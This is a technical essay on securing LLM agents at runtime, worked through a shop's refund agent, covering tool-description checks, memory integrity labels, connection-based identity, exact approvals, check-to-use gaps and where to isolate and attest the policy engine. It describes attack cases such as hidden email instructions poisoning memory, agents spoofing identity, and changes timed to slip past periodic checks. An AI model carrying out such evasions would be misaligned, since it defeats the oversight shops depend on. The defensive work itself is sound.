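Tool descriptions show the difference. Suppose a supplier signs a description that reads "looks up a customer's balance", but the tool also closes accounts with a zero balance. The signature is valid and the hash matches, and a policy engine that allows every lookup will allow this call too. This can happen without any dishonesty if a programmer adds the account-closing step and forgets to update the description.

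*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in Agent Skills, a common format for skills. A skill's author can declare what the skill needs, but the standard doesn't require a harness to enforce the declaration. The paper contrasts this with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in 2024. A plugin could perform only the operations listed in its manifest, and it ran on its provider's server. Typed lists of operations were too limited for many complicated procedures, and few developers adopted them.

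Li and colleagues also cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. That figure includes skills with careless code as well as malicious ones, but it still means a shop shouldn't take a skill's description as proof of what the skill does.

The best protection is to enforce a tool's description. If a tool claims only to read balances, the shop can give it a database login that can't write. Then if the description is false and the tool tries to close an account, it gets an error. When the shop can't limit a tool this way, an engineer can run it on test accounts and compare the accounts before and after. This test will miss anything the tool does only in unusual cases.

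The engine also shouldn't use the supplier's wording to decide which rule applies. The shop can keep its own table that lists each tool, the hash of its description and the kind of action it performs. If a tool is missing from the table or its description has changed, the engine refuses the call until someone has reviewed the tool. A changed hash shows that the supplier changed the text, but not whether the new text is true.

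Jin and colleagues describe similar limits for Agentao. They offer no formal proof of safety and say operators still need secure tools and careful deployment policies. For misleading tool descriptions, their threat model lists origin checks, metadata validation and a capability review visible to the user. Agentao can put every call through a permission check, but the check won't protect anything if the metadata labels a deletion as a lookup or the host application runs the tool without going through Agentao.

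### Integrity labels for memory and retrieved text

An agent's memory can affect the policy engine's decisions through call parameters, even if the engine never reads that memory. Suppose a customer's email says that refunds should go to a new bank account, and the agent saves this as a note. A month later, the agent reads the note and puts the account number into a refund call, with nothing in the call to show that the number came from an email.

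Testing the note might not reveal a problem. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that memory, startup files, tool descriptions and skills can hold instructions that have no effect until some later condition occurs. He lists provenance for stored data among the most reliable controls. His full scenario, in which many agents turn destructive at once, remains hypothetical. He found no public report of it up to 5 August 2026, although its parts have occurred separately.

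An integrity label provides this provenance by recording where a piece of data came from and how far a check may rely on it. The label stays with the data when the agent copies, summarises or stores it. Anything made from several pieces of data gets the lowest integrity level among them, as in Biba's low-water-mark rule. In the example, the email has a low level, so the note and the account number do too. The engine can then refuse to pay a refund to an account number with a low level, or ask the customer to confirm the number by logging in.

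The harness has to attach the label and store it where the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent could mark its own note as reliable. Data without a label should get the lowest reliability level, because a label can easily disappear when text passes through a tool that doesn't support them.

Language models make it hard to label data precisely. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The harness can't reliably trace each part of the output to the part of the context that led to it. Once the model has read one email from a stranger, a cautious harness must give a low label to everything the model writes, even a correct account number from the order record.

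One way to avoid this is to have the harness supply important values instead of the model. For a refund, the agent names the order, and the harness copies the account number from the order record into the call. The number keeps its high label because the model didn't produce it. The agent can still name the wrong order, so the engine has to check that the refund request belongs to the customer on that order.

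Restrictions travel in much the same way in the system that Tripathi and colleagues built, though they attach to agents and calls more than to individual pieces of data. The system combines the security profiles of a caller and its sub-agent by an operation called a join:

join(P, Q) = the least restrictive profile that is at least as strict as both P and Q

If profile P forbids email outside the company and profile Q requires approval for payments, their join does both. It is stricter than either profile alone, which could not happen if profiles were ranked on a single scale from low to high. The sub-agent also inherits memory limits and human-approval requirements.

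In the paper's evaluation, agents under these restrictions completed 86.9% of their tasks. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the restrictions, so the restrictions don't account for all of the remaining 13.1%. To measure their effect on task completion, a buyer has to run the same tasks without the system and compare the results, as Zhou and colleagues did for the low-water-mark rule.

A shop can avoid some of these restrictions on the agent by requiring a high label only where a rule needs one, such as for the destination of a refund. The agent can then still answer questions and draft replies after it reads a stranger's email.

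Labels also help after an incident. If the shop learns that an email was fraudulent, it can find every note that came from that email. Without labels, it may have to discard the agent's whole memory or restore an older copy that already contains the false note.

### Identity should come from the connection

The engine must know which agent is calling, because different agents have different permissions. Suppose the shop's support agent needs approval above $200 and its finance agent only above $5,000. If agents fill in the "agent" field of their own requests, the support agent can get the higher limit by entering the finance agent's name. It might do so by accident, for instance by copying an old request.

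Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a better arrangement, which works like this:

1. The platform that runs the agent observes facts that the agent can't choose, such as which program it is, where it runs and under which account.
2. From these facts, the platform issues a credential that expires within minutes.
3. The agent uses the credential to open an encrypted connection on which both sides prove who they are.
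4. The engine takes the agent's name from that connection and ignores any name in the request.

The engine can still compare the name in the request with the connection's name. If they differ, something is wrong, and the engine should refuse the call.

Oswal and Cadeddu note that a system can easily lose this protection. If the engine takes the agent's name from a message header forwarded by the agent's software, the agent is again choosing its own identity. The same can happen when a gateway sits between the agent and the engine, because the connection then authenticates only the gateway. The gateway must therefore authenticate the agent and replace any name the agent supplied, and the engine must accept forwarded names only from the gateway. This makes the gateway part of the trusted computing base.

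Giving an agent a person's login has a similar defect, because the connection then proves only the person's identity.

Each agent needs a small helper program to obtain its credentials, which adds work for the operator. Both authors work for Aurite AI, which sells such a system and has run it only in private pilots. Their paper reports no measured results, but the argument for using the connection doesn't depend on them, because a value that the agent can choose freely is no evidence of who the agent is.

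If a hidden instruction in an email has misled the support agent, the connection still correctly identifies it as the support agent. The engine uses that identity to determine whose limits to apply, but the other checks have to decide whether the request is a good one.

### Session history should come from the enforcement point

The rule about email after opening a confidential file and the shop's total of earlier refunds both depend on the session history. In both cases, a missing entry is more dangerous than a false one because the engine allows an action if the history contains no reason to block it.

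The enforcement point is well placed to write this history, since every governed action passes through it. It can record each call on release and add the result when the tool returns. The agent should have no permission to edit or delete entries, and linking and signing them can make later changes detectable.

A harness may also have the model summarize a long session so that the model has less to read. The agent can use the summary, but the engine should never read it as history. If the model leaves out "opened the salary file" because it seems unimportant, the summary lacks the fact that the email rule depends on. The engine needs the original entries or a few facts that it extracted from them itself, such as "has opened confidential data" or "has refunded $180 on this order".

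The shop can check the history for gaps by comparing it with records that the agent's side doesn't control. If the payment service lists 41 refunds and the history lists 40, either an entry has disappeared or a refund bypassed the enforcement point. The shop should stop further refunds until it knows which.

### Approvals should cover one exact action

An approval is the most powerful record the engine reads, because it permits something the rules would otherwise forbid. The shop has already decided that only an approval service may write approvals. That service should run under its own account, and the agent should be able to request an approval but never issue one.

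When the agent asks for a $400 refund, the service shows the supervisor the order, amount and destination from the call itself. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because she would then be approving the summary while the engine carries out the call. She agrees through her own login, and the service signs a record with these contents:

| The approval contains | What this prevents |
|---|---|
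| Action, order number, amount and destination | An approval for one refund from covering another |
| The agent's identity | One agent from using another's approval |
| The supervisor's identity | An approval from someone without authority |
| An expiry time | A forgotten approval from working next month |
| A number that the engine accepts only once | The same approval from paying twice |

The engine checks the signature and compares each field with the call. If the agent changes the amount from $400 to $410, the approval no longer matches and the engine refuses the call. For a call with many parameters, the service can sign a hash of the whole call instead of listing every field. Any change then requires a new approval, so even a corrected spelling in the customer's message sends the supervisor another request. The shop can reduce these requests by signing only the fields that affect the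 money.

Many agent products use much broader approvals. Li and colleagues describe how a user who approves a skill once may give it lasting permission to change files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025, security researchers were able to run real ransomware through a skill the user had approved, because the approval didn't specify which actions it covered.

Sometimes a person needs to approve something broader than one action, as when a manager reviews a whole agent before other departments can use it. Tripathi and colleagues handle this by freezing the security context at the moment of review, so the approval applies to the version the reviewer saw. If somebody later adds a payment tool, the new version needs its own review.

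A false order record will still mislead the supervisor even when the approval service works, so the shop has to protect that record separately. The shop also has to plan for the service breaking down. Refunds above $200 should then wait, while smaller ones can continue because they don't need the service.

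## Keeping what was checked identical to what is used

An approval that names the exact amount and account gives little protection if the payment tool has changed since the shop approved it. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking something and using it, during which it can change.

### The gap in operating systems

Security researchers had described this flaw by the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied a common form of it in Unix programs that run with an administrator's rights. When such a program needs to save data in a user's file, it first checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. If the name starts referring to a different file between these two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this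 flaw.

A program can check one file and then use another because the operating system looks up a file name again each time the program uses it. On Unix, a program that opens a file gets a file descriptor, which stays attached to that file even if the name later leads elsewhere. A program that checks and uses a file through the same descriptor can't end up with a different file, although someone with write access can still change the contents.

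Bishop and Dilger show that an attacker can exploit the flaw only if there is an interval between check and use and someone untrusted can invalidate the check during that interval. Removing either condition prevents the attack. The second condition applies to every folder in a file's path, because anyone who can alter one of them can make the name point to a different file. Similarly, an agent tool's name may lead to a registry, then to a version label, then to a server address, each with its own owner.

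### One approval and months of use

The gap between check and use usually lasts a fraction of a second in a Unix program, but it can last months for an agent. Suppose an engineer at the shop approves a currency tool in January and the agent still uses it in June. By then, what the agent relies on may have changed without any attacker being involved. The supplier may have updated the tool or rewritten a skill's instructions. A model provider may have put a new model behind the same address. A publisher may have moved a container tag (a label such as "stable" on a packaged program) to a newer package.

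Oswal and Cadeddu argue that identity checks, authorisation and logging can all work correctly even when a component has been replaced. Suppose a new version of a library makes the support agent send $150 refunds to customers who never asked for them. The agent still proves its identity, the refunds are small enough to need no approval, and the log records every one accurately.

This is again a vendor's design reasoning without measured outcomes, and the vendor's own product doesn't yet check an agent's components when it decides on a request. But one plausible example is enough to support the argument, and the refund library is one. The other controls are still useful, since the altered library still can't get a $400 refund past the approval rule.

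### Five remedies in order of strength

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version by name | Automatic moves to a newer version | The publisher puts different files behind the name |
| Fix the version by hash | Different files under the same name | The component fetches something else that has changed |
| Hash all the dependencies together | Unnoticed changes in indirect dependencies | Something changes after the check |
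| Recheck at each call | Use of a component that changed before the call | Something changes between the recheck and the use |
| Pass the approved object itself to the executor | A swap between check and use | Facts outside the object change |

A version name such as "converter 2.1" refers to whatever contents the publisher chooses, whereas a hash identifies the contents themselves. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* applies hashing to the agent itself. Any change to the agent's prompts or tools counts as a new registration, which produces a new hash and retires the old version, so upgrades happen only when somebody registers them.

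To see why indirect dependencies matter, suppose the shop's refund skill calls an account checker, which uses a library of bank codes. The checker always fetches the newest library. The shop could compute either of these values:

top-level hash = H(skill)

hash over the set = H(H(skill), H(checker), H(library))

Here H is the hash function. After the library changes, the values might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

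| | When the shop approved the skill | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Refund skill | 3f8a | 3f8a |
| Account checker | b210 | b210 |
| Bank-code library | 77c4 | e95d |
| Top-level hash | 3f8a | 3f8a |
| Hash over the set | 19be | c603 |

The top-level hash covers only the skill's own files, so it still matches and the shop would go on using the skill. The hash over the set no longer matches, because it includes the library's hash. The shop should keep the individual hashes too, since they show which component changed.

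This works only for dependencies the shop knows about. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) audited 549 public skills from Anthropic and OpenAI repositories. Of the 526 skills with extra files, only 21 named all those files in their main instructions. Links in 67 skills led to files outside the skill's own folder, and no skill declared a list of dependencies. The audit looked only for exact file paths, so it can't show how many dependencies a working harness would miss, but it does show that reading a skill's instructions isn't a reliable way to find its dependencies.

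Rechecking a skill when it is loaded can catch changes made after approval. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, built SIGIL, which makes every skill pass through one loader. Before a skill reaches the model, the loader compares it with the version auditors approved. In their tests, this caught every change to a skill stored on the user's machine, assuming nobody could replace the loader. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) adds that a loaded skill should stay fixed for the whole session. Any approved change then creates a new artifact, which must be verified before the next session.

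A check at loading doesn't cover anything the skill fetches later. Even a check at each call leaves a short gap if the harness checks one copy and then fetches another to run. The harness should read the component once into a place where no other program can write, then check and run that copy. Like using a file descriptor, this keeps the check and the use on the same object, but it also prevents other programs from changing the contents in between.

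The same goes for the refund call. If the policy engine only returns "allow" and the agent then sends the call again, the amount may differ. The enforcement point should send the payment service the exact call that the engine approved.

### How ClosureBound combines the remedies

Zhu and Wang put most of these remedies together in ClosureBound, a design for agent skills. For a payment, it works like this:

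1. The monitor finds everything the skill could use to make the payment, including other skills, packages, tools, models and services. It hashes these components, and the links between them, into a single value.
2. A trusted issuer grants permission for that value alone. The grant also limits the recipient and the amount, and it has an expiry time.
3. The monitor checks the proposed payment against the grant and makes a reservation that works only once.
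4. Just before the payment becomes final, the monitor finds and hashes everything again. It also translates the request into a standard form, so that a payment through a web page has to meet the same limits as one through the payment tool.
5. If everything matches, the monitor uses up the reservation and releases the payment. If anything differs, it refuses or asks for a new grant. It also refuses when it can't identify a component or work out what the request would do.

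The links matter because a plain list of hashes doesn't show whether a skill calls a package directly or only through a restricted helper.

The comparison and the use of the reservation must be one indivisible operation, or an update could still happen between them. The payment service must also accept only the request that the monitor approved. If a service can't do this, Zhu and Wang don't claim that ClosureBound closes the gap between check and use.

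They tested the design on 40 invented cases, of which 32 were unsafe and 8 harmless, and compared it with weaker versions.

| What the monitor checks | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Only what the skill states about itself | 32 |
| The top-level skill | 26 |
| All the dependencies, at loading | 20 |
| The effect, just before it becomes final | 16 |
| All the dependencies and the effect, in advance only | 8 |
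| All the dependencies and the effect, again just before it becomes final | 0 |

No version refused a harmless case. A separate search through all 84,608 states of a small model found no violation of the design's rules.

Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and each weaker version leaves out a check that some of the cases need. This makes the zero good evidence that the parts work together as intended, but not of how many real attacks the design would stop. Both authors are affiliated with the company Accentrust. They haven't released the test program, so outsiders can't yet repeat the results.

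The main drawback in daily use is that every material update requires a new grant. An organization could reduce this work by having a trusted policy approve a range of versions in advance, but the range must have limits. A policy that approves "the newest version" doesn't meet this requirement because it would accept any future release.

### What hashing can't fix

A hash helps when the shop has a copy of something that is supposed to stay the same. Hosted models, live data and the circumstances behind an approval don't fit that description.

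When a model is hosted, the shop has no file to hash. Zhu and Wang distinguish a service's address, its published interface and the software that actually runs. Many services let customers verify the address and the interface but not the software. The shop can ask for a fixed model version, but this is only a version name. It can also rerun the same test questions every day, which will reveal large changes in behaviour but miss small ones. These measures matter most where the model's answer feeds into a policy decision.

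Live data is supposed to change. Suppose a customer paid $200 and two agents each request a $150 refund on the same order at the same moment. Both requests pass the check because the shop has refunded nothing yet, and the shop pays out $300. The shop can prevent this by checking the order and recording the refund in one database transaction, which makes the second request wait and then fail. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports a related weakness in Kyvvu's product, which may miss violations when many agents act at once because updates to their shared state take time to spread.

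Agents also rely on their own earlier reading. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo and found that in 56 of them a later tool call depended on something that an earlier call had read. A change in between could spoil those tasks, but that doesn't mean an attacker could make the change. They tried three repairs with the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
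- An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Joining two tool calls into one cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Joining the calls helped most, but it only shortens the gap between check and use, so the shop's refunds need the transaction. Web pages are harder because the shop doesn't control them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Such an agent should read the page again immediately before it acts.

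Approvals go stale in a similar way. A supervisor may approve a $400 refund at 10:00, and the customer's bank may return the money at 10:20. The approval still matches the call exactly, but the reason for it has gone. The shop can limit this problem in three ways:

- Expiry ends an approval after a set time, even if nobody has noticed a problem.
- A freshness value shows that evidence is current. It can be a random number that the engine sends with a question and that the signed answer must repeat, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. It can also be a counter that rises with every change. If the supervisor approved the refund when the order's counter stood at 7, the approval fails once the counter reaches 8.
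- Revocation withdraws an approval before it expires. It works only after someone has noticed the problem, and only if the engine looks for withdrawals.

In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, the engine checks a kill switch on every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action instead of waiting for its short-lived credential to expire.

Since July 2026, the MCP standard has let a server state how long a client may keep a stored copy of its list of tools. Zhu and Wang warn that this expiry time is only advice about storage and doesn't prove that an old approval covers a newer version of a tool.

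### How long a changed component stays in use

Suppose the shop rechecks its components every hour and one of them changes at a random moment. The time until the next check is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The expected exposure is 30 minutes and the maximum is 60. For any fixed interval T between checks,

expected exposure = T / 2

maximum exposure = T

This assumes that each check finds the change and that the shop stops using the component at once. If the shop makes 20 refunds an hour around the clock, the choices compare as follows:

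| When the shop checks | Expected exposure | Maximum exposure | Expected refunds affected | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 240 | 1 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 | 24 |
| Every minute | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | About 0.2 | 1,440 |
| At each refund | The gap between check and use | The same gap | Close to 0 | 480 |

For this shop, checking at each refund requires a third as many checks as checking every minute and leaves less exposure. It also adds little delay. Shen and colleagues measured average registry lookup times of 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on the type of registry. At 158 milliseconds each, 480 lookups a day add about 76 seconds of waiting.

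If a company's agents make a million calls a day, consulting the registry at every call would add almost 44 hours of waiting a day across all its agents. The company could instead compare hashes on its own machines at each call, which took SIGIL at most 0.495 milliseconds, and consult the registry once an hour. Altered files would fail the check at the next call, but a version the auditors had withdrawn could stay in use for up to an hour.

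Reduced availability may be a bigger problem than added delay. If every refund needs a registry lookup and the engine fails closed, a registry failure stops all refunds. That is a reasonable tradeoff for payments, but hourly checks are enough for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

The 30-minute average also assumes that the change is unrelated to the schedule. An attacker who knows the schedule could make a change after one check and undo it before the next, so the hourly check would never find it. A counter that only increases would still reveal the change. The shop could also check at a random minute within each hour so that nobody can plan around the next check, though this raises the expected exposure to 35 minutes and the maximum to almost two hours.

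These figures hold only while the checker is working. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one verifier in their system verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The shop should therefore raise an alarm when a check fails and whenever an hour passes without a completed check.

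## Isolating the enforcement point and proving that it is intact

Rechecking every component at each refund does little good if the agent can change the program that does the rechecking. Where that program runs mostly determines whether the agent can change it. The shop can put it inside the agent's own process, in a separate process or gateway, in the operating system, or in memory that the processor protects even from the people who run the machine.

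Arguments about where to put the enforcement point often confuse two kinds of compromise. In the milder kind, a hidden instruction in an email misleads the model. The model still produces only text, so it can act only by requesting tool calls, and a working check will inspect each request. In the worse kind, an attacker's code runs inside the agent's process, for example because a tool loaded a malicious package. That code can do anything the process can, without requesting a tool call. A tool that runs scripts written by the model can turn the milder compromise into the worse one.

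| Placement | What hostile code in the agent's process can still reach | What the shop has to trust | Delay | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The engine, its rules in memory and every credential the process holds | Everything in the process, including each tool and package | Under 0.1 ms | A few lines of code |
| A separate process or gateway | Any service that accepts the agent's own credentials | The gateway and the system it runs on | Often 1 to 10 ms for the network, plus the check | A new service, often with a helper for each agent |
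| The operating system | Whatever the rules permit, including the contents of permitted connections | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and whoever sets its rules | Usually small, at each file or network operation | Rules for each machine and tool |
| Hardware-protected memory | The same as with a gateway, if the design also separates the agent from the engine | The processor, its manufacturer and the protected code | Varies widely with the design | Suitable machines and a service that checks them |

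The times in the first two rows come from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers the company's Agent Governance Toolkit.

### The case for a shared process

That toolkit usually runs inside the agent's process. It attaches to agent frameworks' existing extension points, so a developer can add it with an install command and a little configuration. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists packages for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET, and explains that the toolkit intercepts actions as they happen, rather than offering an optional wrapper, because people tend not to adopt optional security. According to Siddique's *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026), this arrangement needs no proxy and no sidecar (a helper program that runs beside the agent).

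Speed is the weaker part of this case. At 480 refunds a day, checks of 0.1 ms would add a total of 48 ms of waiting, and network trips of 10 ms would add 4.8 seconds. No customer would notice either. The difference starts to matter at a million calls a day, where the totals are 100 seconds and almost three hours. Ease of adoption matters at any size, because a team that could install a check this week might never get around to building a gateway.

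*AgentKernel* argues that the convenience of a shared process never outweighs its drawbacks. Policies, prompts and tools are all in the same process, so nobody can audit or replace one of them independently. A check attached to a tool call also covers only the parameters passed to the tool. If the tool starts another program, the check can't monitor what that program does.

Microsoft doesn't dispute the central point. Its documentation describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation, and recommends using it as one layer among several. The PyPI page for the toolkit's policy engine, *Agent OS*, advises running agents in containers for true isolation. But if the engine is a library inside the agent, a container around the agent also holds the engine. The container protects the rest of the machine from both, but doesn't protect the engine from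 the agent.

Oswal and Cadeddu have an organisational objection as well. When the checks live in the agent's code, the same team changes both, in the same release and under the same deadline. Yet they accept that in-process checks are simpler, faster and sufficient if three conditions hold:

- The agent's set of actions is small, fixed and known in advance.
- The agent runs in a single trust domain and deals with no outside parties.
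- No third party will ever need convincing of what the agent did.

This concession is more believable because Oswal and Cadeddu sell the alternative. An agent that sorts the shop's own product photos into folders would meet all three conditions. The refund agent fails two of them, because it deals with customers and because a customer or a bank may later dispute what it did. A cautious shop would also require that no tool run code supplied by the model or a stranger.

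Moving the engine to another machine does not prevent failures caused by missing or mismatched rules. According to Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, the toolkit's engine refuses an action when an error interrupts the evaluation, but it allows every action when no policies are loaded. A dashboard may still show the agent as "governed" in that case. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape a rule that matches tools by name. Strict mode prevents both problems by denying everything that no rule allows.

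### Moving the engine out of the agent's process

The same toolkit can also run outside the agent. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) describes running it on Kubernetes as a sidecar in a separate container, and Microsoft's *Securing MCP* places it between an agent's MCP client and the tool servers. *AgentKernel*'s criticism therefore applies only to one way of installing the toolkit, so a buyer should ask where the engine will run in the actual deployment.

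Once the engine has its own process, hostile code in the agent can't simply rewrite the engine's memory, but it may still be able to tamper with the requests the agent sends. The toolkit's engine keeps no state between requests, so each request must include its own context. In mosiddi's example, the calling code supplies the agent's name and the list of policies that apply to it. If the shop let the agent's process do this for a sidecar, hostile code could leave the refund policy off the list. To prevent this, the sidecar has to take the agent's name from the connection and look up the policies itself.

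A separate engine may also be unable to stop the agent from acting. In Oswal and Cadeddu's email example, the agent asks the engine for permission, the engine returns its decision, and the agent then sends the email or doesn't. An honest agent will obey the decision, but a compromised one that holds its own email credential can send the email after a refusal or without asking.

Network rules may not help as much as the shop expects. On Kubernetes, containers that run together in a unit called a pod share a network address, and the standard network rules apply to the whole pod. A rule that lets the sidecar reach the payment service therefore lets the agent reach it too. The shop can solve this by giving the payment credential only to the gateway and having the gateway make the payment. The agent can still send messages to the payment service, but the service will reject them.

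The drawbacks are mostly practical. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each agent needs an extra container, a shared storage volume, a registration entry and a change to its deployment, and they call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, but most of that code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the effort the first did. If the gateway fails closed, an outage also stops every agent.

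An outside engine also reduces privacy, because it has to receive some of each call's parameters. A rule that denies unlisted actions doesn't limit which parameters the engine receives. If an administrator makes one more customer field visible to the engine, no action fails and no alarm goes off. The refund gateway needs the order, the amount and the destination, but not the customer's letter.

### What the operating system can and can't see

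A kernel handles every file that a program opens and every connection it makes, so it can catch an extra program that a tool starts without going through a check. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a version of this for Windows, in which a company can require an isolation feature called MXC for its agents and centrally manage the rules about which files they may use.

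The kernel's weakness is that it can't distinguish actions by their meaning. A $40 refund and a $400 refund are both encrypted messages to the same server. *AgentKernel* gives several examples of attacks that look normal at this level, including a hidden instruction in a tool's reply, which is well-formed data, and an agent handing a job to a more powerful sub-agent, which is one program communicating with another.

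*AgentKernel* therefore proposes two layers. The upper layer decides whether to allow an action based on its meaning, then translates that permission into limits that the ordinary kernel enforces on the tool and every process the tool starts. For a refund, the limits might allow one connection to the payment service and no file access. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* uses a similar stack, with kernel-level controls between a managed workspace and a layer of signed policies, because each layer can enforce something the one beneath it can't.

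*AgentKernel* also claims that a boundary like this makes agents more capable, because an operator who knows the limits will hold can allow more tools and riskier inputs. That is plausible, but it depends on the limits holding. The kernel is now part of the trusted computing base, and Linux is far larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too big to verify. Microsoft notes that research shows language models getting better at escaping sandboxes, and its roadmap includes adding micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines. A virtual machine normally has its own kernel, so an agent that breaks that kernel still has to get past the layer that separates the virtual machines.

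### Measured boot and remote attestation

All of these placements require trusting whoever runs the machine. If the shop rents its server, the cloud company controls the software beneath the operating system and could change the policy engine in memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this because the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the cloud company's software from reading or altering it.

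The shop still needs to know which program is running in that protected memory. It can find out through remote attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of its own state for someone elsewhere to check. The evidence usually begins with measured boot. Before each program starts the next one, it hashes the next program and adds the hash to a register in a security chip. The register accepts only one operation:

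new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

For firmware F, operating system O and policy engine E, the register goes through these values:

R1 = H(0, H(F))

R2 = H(R1, H(O))

R3 = H(R2, H(E))

No program can set the register to a value of its choice. A modified engine can add more hashes after its own, but it can't remove its own hash or return the register to R3. Only a restart clears the register, and then the measuring begins again. AEGIS stops a machine when a check fails, whereas measured boot lets any program start and only records evidence for someone else to act on.

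For the shop, that is the service that stores the payment credential. The exchange works like this:

1. **Measure.** The server starts up and builds the register value as above. The engine then creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. **Sign.** The credential service sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register value and the engine's public key, using a signing key that never leaves the chip.
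3. **Compare.** A verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the random number is the one just sent. It then compares the register with the reference value, which it has calculated from the hashes of approved software.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the credential service encrypts the payment credential with the engine's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

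The signed evidence has to include the public key. Otherwise, a hostile program could pass the random number to a genuine server, return that server's answer as its own and collect the credential.

Under this scheme, a modified engine can still run and approve any refund, but it can't pay the refund because it never receives the credential. The scheme works only if the credential isn't also stored in a settings file.

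RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, gives standard names to the parties in such an exchange. They fit the shop as follows:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who plays it for the shop | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the engine | Signed evidence |
| Verifier | A checking service | A judgement of the evidence |
| Relying party | The credential service | The decision to release the credential |
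| Reference value provider | The suppliers of the engine and operating system | Hashes of approved versions |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer | A statement that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip |

The verifier and the relying party each decide by rules that their owners set. One organisation can play several roles, but if the cloud company runs the verifier, the shop is again trusting the party it wanted to check.

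RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the server sends the evidence to the verifier and passes the result to the credential service. In the background-check model, the credential service receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when many services need the same result, but the result can go out of date while the server holds it, so the background-check model is safer for a payment credential.

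### Omega's three privilege levels

A confidential virtual machine keeps the cloud company out, but by default all the code inside it has the same privileges. An agent and its policy engine in the same virtual machine are therefore no better separated than on an ordinary server. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built Omega to separate them. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides one confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, with 0 as the most powerful:

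- Level 0 holds a small monitor that oversees the measured start-up and sets up the other levels.
- Level 1 holds the platform that manages storage and graphics processors, along with the orchestrator, which starts agents, intercepts what they do and enforces the policies.
- Level 2 holds the agents, each in its own sandbox, and the service that runs the language model.

The processor blocks code at level 2 from changing memory at levels 0 and 1. A compromised agent can still send any request to the orchestrator, but it can't rewrite the orchestrator's rules or code.

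The obvious alternative is to give each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues measured the overhead of doing so, partly by simulating 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours.

| Measure | One confidential virtual machine per agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | About 18 seconds | Not given |
| Median scheduling delay | 1.8 seconds | About 0.9 seconds with containers |
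| Scheduling delay that 1% of cases exceed | 38 seconds | About 1.7 seconds with containers |
| Small random reads from storage | 273,000 a second | 380,000 in an ordinary virtual machine |
| Small random writes to storage | 207,000 a second | 247,000 in an ordinary virtual machine |

Omega avoids most of this by putting many agents into one virtual machine. According to Bodea and colleagues, it matches the performance of systems with no hardware protection, and its agents exchange messages more than ten times faster than agents in separate confidential virtual machines. In their tests on a benchmark of attacks against MCP, its policies also prevented a range of real-world attacks without stopping the agents from working. These are the designers' own measurements of a research system, on AMD processors and one model of Nvidia graphics processor. They show that hardware protection doesn't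 have to be slow, but a buyer's workload may perform differently.

Attesting everything again for each action would also take time. Omega therefore measures once the parts that stay the same, such as the processor and platform software, and reuses the result. For each agent, it adds only the parts that vary, such as the agent's program. The attestation report combines these into a single identity for the agent. A user who requests a report sends a fresh random number with the request.

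The identity also covers the model, which the shop usually can't hash when someone else hosts it. In Omega, the model runs inside the protected environment on a similarly protected graphics processor, so the report can show which model and which adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour) produced an answer. This works only if the model's provider lets it run there. A provider that serves its best model only from its own machines would have to offer its own attestation.

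### What a match leaves open

A matching hash proves only that the approved program started. If version 4.2 of the policy engine has a flaw, attestation will still confirm that version 4.2 is running. An attacker who later exploits the flaw changes the engine's behaviour but not the hash recorded at startup. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise.

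The measurement also covers only what the designers chose to hash. The shop should include the rule file, because an approved engine with a $50,000 limit would otherwise pass. It can't sensibly include the order record, which changes all day.

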